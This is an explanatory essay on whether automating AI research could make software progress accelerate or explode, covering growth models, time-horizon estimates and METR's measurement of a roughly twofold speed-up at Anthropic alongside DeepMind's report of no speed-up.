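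The author doubted that lessons from smaller models would transfer so badly, and suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model. The company would use perhaps a thousand times less training compute, a loss equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress, but could then run many experiments near its chosen scale. The commenter asked whether anyone could have invented tool use or reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, which may be too weak to show any sign that such methods work.

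How far extra research labour can make up for limited chips probably depends on the kind of improvement. A more efficient way to run the arithmetic on a chip can be tested on a small model, but a method that teaches a model to plan over several days has to be tested on a large one. If so, abundant AI labour would speed up the first kind of work a lot, while a shortage of chips would limit progress on the second.

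Another commenter objected to the SlowCorp scenario. Its 800 employees would each have 625,000 chips and a week to use them, and nobody has developed methods for doing research that way. A field that had always worked under these conditions would have automated its searches and built training runs that finish in a day, so SlowCorp would do better than the author supposes. Part of SlowCorp's handicap comes from being unprepared, and that part is not evidence of how much AutomatedCorp would gain.

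### What this means for a partly automated lab

Better software helps a partly automated lab less than a fully automated one, since it adds AI labour but no people. The gap depends on the automated share of tasks, α. In Tadepalli's model from the Baumol section, a 1% rise in software efficiency raises research capacity by only 0.05% when α is 50%, and by about 0.66% when α is 90%. These figures assume that AI supplies 100 times as much labour as the staff and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61.

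For progress to accelerate without further automation, r would need to be above about 20 at 50% automation and above 1.5 at 90%. If chips also count for two-thirds of the research effort, the threshold at 90% rises to about 4.6, well beyond any estimate for AI in the table above. The required r also rises over time if α stays constant, because human labour on the remaining tasks becomes scarcer relative to the growing supply of AI labour.

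Cunningham and colleagues check the strength of the loop without needing α. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double the lab's research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point.

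Claude models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If every 4.5 points takes a doubling of research effort, the models would have had to make Anthropic's research about 12 times as productive for the loop to sustain itself. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate, and even that is only about 9% per point. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

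That conclusion depends heavily on r. With the tenfold estimate of yearly software progress, r would be 2.1 and the required gain would drop to about 7% per point, below 9%. But the fourfold figure measures staff productivity, and staff are only one input to research. If labour makes up a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises the total by about 1.6 times, or 3% per point, which is less than the required gain under either value of r. So the evidence favours Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion, mainly because chips matter so much.

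Automation also changes how labs use their chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Chips running AI researchers aren't available for experiments, so a lab can end up with more ideas and less computing power to test them.

If a lab's staff can prepare 20 experiments a week and its chips can run 25, staff time is the bottleneck. Suppose AI then takes over most of the preparation, so that the lab can prepare 200 a week. The lab can still run only 25, so a tenfold increase in preparation capacity raises the number of experiments run by only a quarter. Chips are now the bottleneck, and buying more AI labour no longer increases that number.

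From outside, a lab limited by computing looks the same as one limited by its remaining human tasks, since in both cases α rises and progress barely speeds up. But automating another task helps only the second lab. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy way to tell the two apart, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Ho and Whitfill instead propose giving researchers randomly assigned computing budgets and comparing what they discover.

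The lab with 200 proposals can still gain from AI in one way, by running the best 25 instead of the first 25. The size of the gain depends on whether its AI can tell which proposals are best, and judging untested ideas is among the skills AI has been slowest to learn.

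## How fast the human share must shrink

If a lab automated half of its tasks and then stopped automating, software progress would keep accelerating only if r, the returns to software research, were above about 20. Estimates for AI are all far below that. But a real lab would keep automating more tasks as its AI improved, so the human share would shrink. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, and progress keeps accelerating only if the human share shrinks fast enough to make up for that added difficulty.

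Economists first studied this race for whole economies. In their 2019 paper on AI and growth, Aghion, Jones and Jones give an example in which machines do all the research and a richer economy builds more machines. Technology then becomes infinite in a finite time if β, which describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, is below 1. With no duplicated work, this condition is the same as r being above 1. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues more generally that semi-endogenous growth models usually produce explosive growth once an economy can add labour by reinvesting its output.

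If some essential tasks are never automated and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, those tasks eventually limit growth, which then depends on how fast the number of people doing them rises. If that number stays fixed, growth falls toward zero.

Aghion, Jones and Jones also consider automation that never finishes. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Growth then settles at a steady rate, equal to the human share's yearly rate of decline divided by 1 − σ. If the human share falls by 2% a year and σ is 0.5, output grows by 4% a year.

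Lasting growth therefore doesn't require full automation. In that example, however, automation proceeds at a fixed rate. In an AI lab, faster progress also speeds up automation, so growth could accelerate instead of staying steady.

### Two conditions for lasting acceleration

Tadepalli models this possibility for a lab with a fixed staff and a fixed number of chips. He describes the level of AI technology by a single index, A, and links two quantities to it:

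human share: 1 − α = A^(−μ)

AI labour: X = constant × A^η

The exponent μ measures how strongly better technology shrinks the human share of tasks, and η measures how strongly it raises the work AI does per chip. If μ is 1, each doubling of the technology level A halves the human share. After ten doublings, people do 0.1% of the tasks, but their share never reaches zero.

Research capacity, R, cannot exceed the labour of staff and AI added together, which in the long run grows like A^η. It also cannot exceed the human ceiling, the most research that a given number of people can support with unlimited AI labour. Putting the shrinking human share into the formula for that ceiling gives

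maximum R = L × A^(μ/(1−σ))

In the long run, capacity grows as fast as the slower of these two limits. The growth equation from the previous section says that software improves at a rate proportional to R^λ × A^(−β), where λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. If capacity grows like A^m, progress accelerates when λm is greater than β. Since m is the smaller of η and μ/(1−σ), lasting acceleration requires both of these:

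efficiency returns: λη/β > 1

capability returns: λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

Efficiency returns are the r from the previous section, applied to the cost of running AI. They are the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Capability returns are the number of times the human ceiling doubles for the same increase in effort.

Suppose efficiency returns are 2 and capability returns are 0.5. After ten doublings of cumulative research effort, AI labour has grown a million-fold, but the human ceiling has risen only 32-fold. People still do enough of the work that capacity stays near that ceiling, and each new doubling of effort therefore takes longer than the last. More efficient AI can't overcome this slowdown, which is called the Baumol effect.

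If the two numbers are swapped, the ceiling rises a million-fold but AI labour grows only 32-fold, so the lab spreads scarce labour over more and more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers. Without those gains, the lab has a fixed number of AI researchers, who can't keep up when ideas get harder to find.

In this model, AI never takes over the last human task. Progress can still accelerate without limit, and technology becomes infinite in a finite time, if both returns are above 1.

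### From time horizons to the human share

To estimate capability returns, Tadepalli needs to know how fast the human share is shrinking. No public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do, so he uses METR's time horizons instead.

He measures the difficulty of a task by the time a skilled person needs for it, and assumes that an AI can do every task up to its time horizon and none beyond it. The human share is then the fraction of research hours that belong to tasks longer than the horizon. He also assumes that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which this fraction falls by the same proportion each time the length doubles:

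human share = constant × h^(−k)

The human share is proportional to h^(−k), where h is the time horizon and k is the tail index, which is larger when long tasks are rarer. Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31. Each doubling of the horizon leaves 2^(−1.31), or about 40%, of the human share, so it automates about 60% of the work people still do. A human share of 50% would fall to 20% after one doubling, 8% after two and 3% after three.

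METR's time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, so three doublings would take about 13 months. But part of that growth came from larger training runs. Tadepalli attributes 46% of it to better software, and with that part alone, three doublings would take a little over two years.

The value of k comes from 96 tasks that people completed under timed conditions. Only 15 of them took longer than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5, though research projects last for months. Fitting the curve to all tasks longer than one hour, rather than four hours, lowers k to 0.52. Each doubling then automates only 30% of the remaining work, and the human share goes from 50% to 35%, 24% and 17%. A study of open-source developers gives a higher value, 1.87, but the developers were asked for tasks of at most two hours, which left out longer ones.

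Using a task's length to measure its difficulty may be a bigger problem. METR's tasks are scored automatically, have a clear scope and need little outside context. A researcher may need only an afternoon to choose between two research directions, and the conversion counts this choice as automated once AI can do software tasks that take an afternoon. The evidence on which tasks still need people suggests that automation of such judgements lags well behind automation of coding tasks of the same length.

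Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes a related objection to time horizons as a measure of intelligence. An AI with an infinite horizon would do the kinds of tasks in the benchmark with perfect reliability, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to learn efficiently from few examples. In Tadepalli's conversion, however, an infinite horizon would mean that AI does all research tasks.

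Anthropic's own count gives a rough check on the conversion. In METR's sample, tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the hours, so the conversion puts the human share at about 12% for a horizon of 16 hours, which Mythos Preview had reached by April 2026. But in August Anthropic rated only 26% of its research and development work as something Claude could do with high-level supervision. Even if that figure is too low, there is a large gap between it and the roughly 88% that the conversion implies.

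An error in the level of the human share might not matter, because Tadepalli uses only the speed at which the share changes. If real research tasks are harder than METR's by some constant factor, the speed is still right. But the speeds differ too. Anthropic's figure was 1% in March, so its human share fell by a quarter in five months, while the conversion implies a fall of about two-thirds. Anthropic's ratings of its own work are only a rough guide, and the share may change slowly at first and faster later. Still, the ratings suggest that growth in time horizons overstates how quickly the human share is shrinking.

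### What the data give

The usual test for an explosion, according to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, is whether the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs that produced it. Tadepalli applies this test separately to efficiency and capability.

He estimates that the work AI does per chip, on tasks it can already do, grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of research staff grows about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. To calculate capability returns, he multiplies the growth rate of time horizons (1.93) by software's share of that growth (0.46) and by k, then divides by 0.86 × (1 − σ). With σ at 0.61, capability returns are 3.45.

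Both are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each drawing every input at random from a range that spans the published evidence.

| Which conditions hold | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both | 49% |
| Only capability | 37% |
| Only efficiency | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49% figure depends on the ranges he chose, so, as he warns, it is not the probability of an explosion. A more robust result is that efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for the other five inputs combined.

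That growth rate is an average of four very different estimates. The table shows the efficiency returns each one implies.

| What researchers measured | Growth per year | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score, excluding cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computing needed to train language models to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing needed to train image classifiers to a fixed performance | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
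| Gains from training innovations that help models of any size | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

Tadepalli gives the first estimate half the weight and divides the rest equally among the others. Dropping the last one would raise estimated efficiency returns to about 1.24, and giving it more weight would push them below 1.

The low estimate, 0.10, is probably too low, though it is hard to dismiss because the question is what happens when a lab gets no more chips. Of a gain of nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, about 2,700-fold came from changes that help larger models more, and a lab with fixed chips couldn't rely on further gains of that sort. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs may have found such methods because they were scaling up. A lab that could no longer scale up would look for methods suited to the chips it had.

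Even if both conditions hold, an explosion may be slow. Suppose efficiency returns are 1.07, λ is 1, and software efficiency takes nine months to double at first. Each doubling then takes about 4% less time than the one before, and progress takes about 15 years to become ten times as fast. With returns of 2.21, the top of the 95% range for the smaller of the two returns, this takes less than two years. Both cases count as explosions in the 49% figure.

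Tadepalli also concludes that a policymaker who wanted to prevent an explosion should target efficiency, because lowering efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough at his baseline. But the margin of error is far larger than 6%, so nobody could tell whether the reduction had worked or been needed.

### How much depends on σ and the trend

Capability looks like the easier condition to meet, but much of its margin comes from assuming that some kinds of research work can easily make up for others. Putting other values into Tadepalli's formula gives these capability returns:

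| σ | Baseline (horizons double every 131 days, k = 1.31) | Slower horizons (every 196 days) | Lower tail index (k = 0.52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 3.45 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 1.35 | 0.9 | 0.53 |

The 196-day doubling time is METR's trend for 2019 to 2025. Tadepalli prefers the faster trend since 2023 because labs have used AI for research mainly since then. When σ is 0, which is Amdahl's case, the faster trend barely meets the condition and the slower one does not. When σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use for the American economy, both trends meet the condition, but it fails for the lower tail index.

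If the human share shrinks at the slower rate Anthropic had between March and August, capability returns are about 1 instead of 3.45, even with σ at 0.61 and the same split between software and chips.

Tadepalli varied σ between 0 and 0.83 in his simulations. The lower end reflects Whitfill and Wu's near-zero estimate, but they measured how well staff can replace large experiments, not how well one research task can replace another.

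The model's largest omission is the chips that labs need for experiments, as it includes only chips that run AI researchers. Tadepalli calls his paper a theory of what AI labour can contribute, not a full account of computing. He estimates that research inputs grow about 3.2-fold a year if they include chips for experiments, rather than 2.4-fold, which would lower efficiency returns to 0.8. If extra labour counts for only a third as much as an equal increase in both labour and chips, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, efficiency returns would instead fall to about 0.36. Either change makes the efficiency condition fail at the baseline.

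Some factors the model omits could make an explosion more likely. It would treat an AI that chose research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task, which leaves out much of what AI 2027 predicted from superhuman research judgement. The data periods also don't match, since the staff figures begin in late 2022 but the estimate of running costs covers April 2024 to November 2025.

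### Acceleration that fades

The two conditions describe the long run, when people do almost none of the work. Before that, a lab gains much more from each improvement, because rising efficiency comes with a falling human share. At Tadepalli's baseline, the human share falls by 1.26% for each 1% rise in efficiency. For a lab with 100 times as much AI labour as human labour, and σ at 0.61, his formula gives the following:

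| Automated share (α) | Extra research capacity from 1% higher efficiency, human share fixed | The same, human share shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05% | 3.0% |
| 90% | 0.66% | 1.5% |
| 99% | 0.99% | 0.99% |

Progress accelerates when this percentage times r is above 1. If r is 0.8, the products in the last column are 2.4, 1.2 and 0.8. Progress would accelerate while automation rose from half to nine-tenths of the tasks, then start to slow as the human share approached 1%. The lab would have accelerated for a long time without ever meeting the efficiency condition.

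*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same difficulty with a "recursive reproduction number", a concept borrowed from the study of epidemics. It compares how strong the feedback is with how fast research gets harder. The effect of each improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and weakens if it is below 1. A lab can be above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. It can also make rapid progress while below 1, for example because its researchers are very productive for other reasons.

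### If people always keep 1% of the tasks

If the human share shrinks to 1% and stays there, either because AI can't do the remaining tasks or because the lab reserves them for people, the human ceiling stops rising and capability returns fall to zero. Progress must then eventually slow down, however efficient the AI becomes.

How soon this happens depends on σ. The next table includes the capacity of a lab with 1,000 times as much AI labour as human labour, roughly the ratio implied by Chan, Winter and colleagues' estimate of how much research labour one developer's chips could supply. Ceilings and capacities are multiples of what the staff could do alone.

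| σ | Human ceiling | Capacity with 1,000 times as much AI labour | Progress before growth falls back to its old pace, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | up to 4 |
| 0.3 | 720 | 610 | up to 6 |
| 0.61 | 134,000 | 960 | up to 11 |

The last column assumes that r is 1 and that software efficiency used to triple every year. Progress then stays faster than that until software efficiency has risen by the same factor as the ceiling. A 100-fold gain equals about four years of progress at the old pace, and a 134,000-fold gain equals nearly eleven years.

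The last 1% reduces the lab's potential capacity by nine-tenths if σ is 0, but by about 4% if σ is 0.61. In the second case, the ceiling would have little effect until the lab's AI labour had grown at least another tenfold. Either way, the lab would still get only a burst of progress, but eleven years' worth of progress in a much shorter time could matter as much to the rest of the world as endless acceleration.

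When a lab keeps people involved on purpose, the resulting slowdown also depends on σ. If nothing can substitute for human approvals, reserving 1% of the work for people would slow the lab a great deal. If other work can partly make up for them, the lab could reserve 1% for a long time with little slowdown. Approvals are probably closer to the first case, because more experiments can't replace a decision that only a manager may make.

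### Loops that run through the economy

A lab's number of chips can grow. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors, where discoveries and automation in one make research in the others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. In their model, growth explodes if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

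Two feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate growth alone can do so together. Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.8% and chip progress by 0.3%, while a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip progress by 0.8% and software progress by 0.3%. With either loop alone, growth slows, because a 1% improvement raises the pace by less than 1%. If software and chips both improve by 1%, the pace of each rises by 1.1%, and growth accelerates.

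The full test arranges all these effects in a grid, with a row and a column for each input. Growth accelerates if the grid's dominant eigenvalue, the factor by which it stretches the fastest-growing mix of inputs, is above 1. In the example above, the eigenvalue is 1.1. A column on the same research in World Commerce Review gives the condition in terms of money, with growth exploding when each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

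In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and 5% of the other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. They also find that bottlenecks don't change this result if task automation advances fast enough, which is close to Tadepalli's condition on capability. But the simulation starts from full automation of software research, so it shows what could follow that point and gives little indication of how long a partly automated lab would need to reach it.

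Cunningham and colleagues use a test that leaves out the human share. The product of three numbers must exceed 1: the returns to research, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to software efficiency. The previous section's threshold of 15% more research effort for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with at most 9% for recent Claude models, comes from this test.

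| | Tadepalli | Davidson and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can grow | Software only | Several research sectors, and the output that pays for them | Software in the main test |
| Human share | Shrinks for ever but never reaches zero | Zero in software research, 95% elsewhere (simulation) | Not needed |
| Condition for acceleration | Efficiency and capability returns both above 1 | Technological and economic loops outweigh harder ideas | Each index point adds at least 15% to research effort |
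| Finding | Both conditions hold in 49% of draws | Infinite output within six years (simulation) | About 9% per point so far |

The last two rows of the table don't directly conflict, because Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of the loop in the recent past, while Tadepalli asks where it will end up. Their numbers can still be compared. If staff really became four times as productive while Claude gained 16 index points, research labour rose by about 0.56% for each 1% gain in efficiency or its equivalent in training chips. At Tadepalli's baseline, it should rise by about 3% in a lab that has automated half its tasks. Different indexes may explain part of the gap, but the fourfold figure is itself probably too high, and a lower one would widen the gap. Like the Anthropic task ratings, the gap suggests that his baseline automates research too quickly.

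The test by Cunningham and colleagues also has a weakness, because the response of research effort to capability isn't constant. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Because the response is rising, its past average is a poor guide to its present or future size. In a note for METR, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. They have not yet tried to estimate the economic loops, which would require five more numbers.

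Cunningham and colleagues also describe ways in which the loop could strengthen and then fail. One is that AI may speed up only part of the work of making software efficient. Suppose two steps of training each use half the computing, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient, which is Amdahl's law applied to computing instead of working hours. Some parts also have a low natural limit. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, research can at most double that. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting bursts "growth spurts" and expect the largest in work that is easy to verify.

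The other is that AI may improve mainly at the skills AI research needs. The loop requires only the narrow abilities that improve algorithms, such as tuning code against a clear score. AI could get better at them at an accelerating rate while making ordinary progress at most of the work that people pay for. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

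### The time each generation takes

In these models, an explosion means that technology becomes infinite by a particular date. Few people expect that to happen. The result comes partly from treating progress as continuous, so that each improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, a lab has to design, train and deploy a better model before that model can do any research. Ord calls the time for one such cycle the generation time.

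Each trip around the loop adds a finite amount of capability. For its capability to become infinite by some date, an AI system would have to go around the loop infinitely many times before then. This is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

Suppose the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. The times add up to 60 months, so the lab would get through infinitely many generations in five years. If the generations instead take 12 months, 6, 4, 3 and so on (12 divided by the generation's number), the total time grows without limit, and capability never becomes infinite on any date. Ord shows that this holds however much each generation adds. Conversely, capability would become infinite by a finite date even if each generation added only a small, shrinking improvement, provided that the improvements added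 up without limit and the times shrank fast enough to add up to a finite total.

This changes what Tadepalli's conditions mean, but they still apply. If both returns are above 1, progress can still accelerate, but it need not become infinite. Ord regards acceleration without infinite progress as the default once a model includes generation time. For example, if growth were 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, progress would be faster than exponential but would never become infinite.

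Generation time almost certainly has a minimum, because labs can shorten training runs but some time must still pass before a new model exists. Suppose each generation doubles software efficiency, and generation time falls from 12 months to 3 and no further. Progress speeds up from a doubling every year to a 16-fold gain every year, and stays at that pace. Ord expects a similar pattern, with progress moving from exponential growth at human speed to much faster exponential growth at machine speed, then leveling off as the technology nears its limits.

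Not every improvement needs a new model. A lab can install faster code for running its AI within hours, and agents can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds. But Ord argues that these quick loops cover only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they would soon run out of gains if the model itself stayed the same. The low natural limits that Cunningham and colleagues describe support this. Epoch AI suggests that limits on how much work researchers can do in parallel could delay a singularity, and these limits would also slow each trip around the loop.

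Ord also shows that measurements over a short period can't settle whether progress will become infinite, because the answer depends on how the loop behaves at every later stage. He suggests that governments could require labs to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it. These reports would show whether more automation was still shortening the cycle or whether training time had become the limit.

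A finite explosion could still be dangerous. Ord points out that if automation made progress ten times as fast and then never sped it up again, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

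## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

A tenfold speed-up in AI progress is still hypothetical. The best outside estimate for any company, from November 2026, is that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as it used to. Other measurements are narrower, such as how long a programming task takes or how productive researchers feel, and their results range from a slowdown to a twelvefold gain.

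### Developers who thought they were faster

In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, programs whose code anyone can read and improve. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, such as fixing bugs, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

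This trial is now a poor measure of what AI can do, because it used early-2025 models and the developers knew their own code so well that a tool had little to add. It is still useful as evidence of how unreliable self-reports can be, because the developers misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points just after finishing the work.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025. Developers who returned from the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and new recruits in 4% less, but the margin of error for both groups included no gain. These figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most. METR also struggled to time people who were running several agents at once. It concluded that AI was probably saving developers more time than a year before,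 but it could not estimate how much.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists the new data among its work on better ways to assess AI R&D acceleration. METR needed them because a randomised trial requires people willing to work without AI, and they were becoming scarce. METR's *Notes* describes one alternative, in which Amy Deng analysed 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff working with Claude Code. But transcripts can only give an upper bound on the gain, partly because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

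### What Anthropic's staff report

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is much easier than measuring the effect. *wunan's Shortform* cites figures from one of Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. Heavy Claude users at the company reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x. One reader didn't believe the numbers because METR's trial had shown people overestimating AI's effect on their own work.

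In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, partly on the basis of a staff survey. METR reviewed the report and objected that the survey's sample was too small, its answer options too coarse and its framing poor, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

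METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* no longer objected to how Anthropic presented the evidence, but it repeated the advice to survey more people and offer more detailed answer choices.

Anthropic's later numbers are much higher. After the fourfold uplift reported for Mythos Preview, staff estimated an uplift of about 12 times for the company's most capable internal model in October 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the second estimate came from informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji reactions, and that METR treated it as very loose evidence.

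Anthropic says the eightfold rise in the code its staff merge almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. In one of the METR notes, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions the rise still implies an uplift of more than two times from coding agents alone. As an illustration, suppose coding used to be a third of the job and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 1. Eight times as much code then raises total output by a factor of 8^(1/3), or 2. If σ is instead 0.61 and nobody moves to other tasks, output rises by a factor of only about 1.6.

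None of these numbers directly measures how much the company as a whole has sped up. A commenter on Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* pointed out that how much faster individual employees work on average does not determine how fast the overall work goes. Another replied that a sensible company would move people and money to whatever is now holding it back. Both points are right, but moving people and money takes time.

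### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR tried to measure Anthropic's progress directly. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its chips between safety research and making models more capable.

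METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. To include models that Anthropic never released, METR dated them by when most employees got access. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

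The interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Brinsa explains that other assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case 1.9 is too high. The other is that competitors tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 is probably too low.

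After weighing all its evidence, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The estimate applies to well-specified tasks that a program or another model can grade. Skill at these may not carry over to messier work. For example, according to another METR note, recent agents wrote code that passed the tests in a standard benchmark, but project maintainers would reject about half of it. Anthropic's best models already solve most of the questions in its benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to measure.

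METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this subjective estimate substantially uncertain. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Other factors probably contributed a lot in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was the biggest cause of the speed-up. Another said AI lets people try far more experiments, some of which they used to skip because each idea took a day or two to implement. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the gain came from AI.

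So far AI mostly speeds up people's research. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers saw "signs of life". Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also found no bottlenecks, such as a shortage of chips or data, holding progress back.

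Readers can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. The 1.9 figure is the part of the case that METR could publish, but METR's overall judgement also rests on unpublished evidence, which may be stronger or weaker.

### Anthropic's own estimates

Three months earlier, the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had described the help from AI as significant but put the speed-up below twofold. METR also read the private version, whose central estimate was just under twofold. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. Chan and Huamani quote METR's verdict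 that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The difference between "just under two" and "two" matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage risks from its models. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI. In the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed this early warning threshold. Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.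 Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

The next table collects the estimates. Those for Anthropic's system cards come from Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement).

| Who made the estimate | Speed-up of progress at Anthropic | What it is based on |
|---|---|---|
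| Anthropic, August, public | Below 2 | Its own judgement |
| Anthropic, August, private | Just under 2 | Internal data |
| Anthropic, system card for Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 | Its own judgement |
| Anthropic, system card for a Haiku model | About 1.7 | Trend in index scores |
| METR, November | 1.9 | Index scores, including unreleased models |
| METR, November | 1.4 | Index scores, including other developers' models |
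| METR, November | About 2 | All evidence, much of it redacted |

Nearly all of these estimates depend on Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They also differ in what they measure, since some count the whole acceleration and others only the part due to AI. If AI's share is 80%, METR's figure, then AI's part of a doubling in the pace of progress is a speedup of about 1.8 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts AI's part at 1.7 times.

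### Google DeepMind sees no speed-up

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its AI progress had not accelerated significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, said AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported.

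These statements don't necessarily conflict. Ideas get harder to find, so a lab needs ever more research labour just to keep its old pace. AI could have supplied most of DeepMind's extra labour, and so been a major factor in its gains, while the rate of progress stayed the same. Newer models may also have changed the situation in the weeks between the report and the interview. Nobody outside the company has tested either explanation.

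The difference from Anthropic has several possible causes. One is that Anthropic bought chips faster. METR checked this against internal data and ruled out faster growth in training compute, but it has not publicly ruled out faster growth in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments.

Anthropic may also have been catching up after a slow period. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons the true acceleration could be lower. The drop to 1.4 with other developers' models is consistent with this being part of the explanation, but it is partial evidence at best, because competitors tuning their models to benchmarks could cause the same drop.

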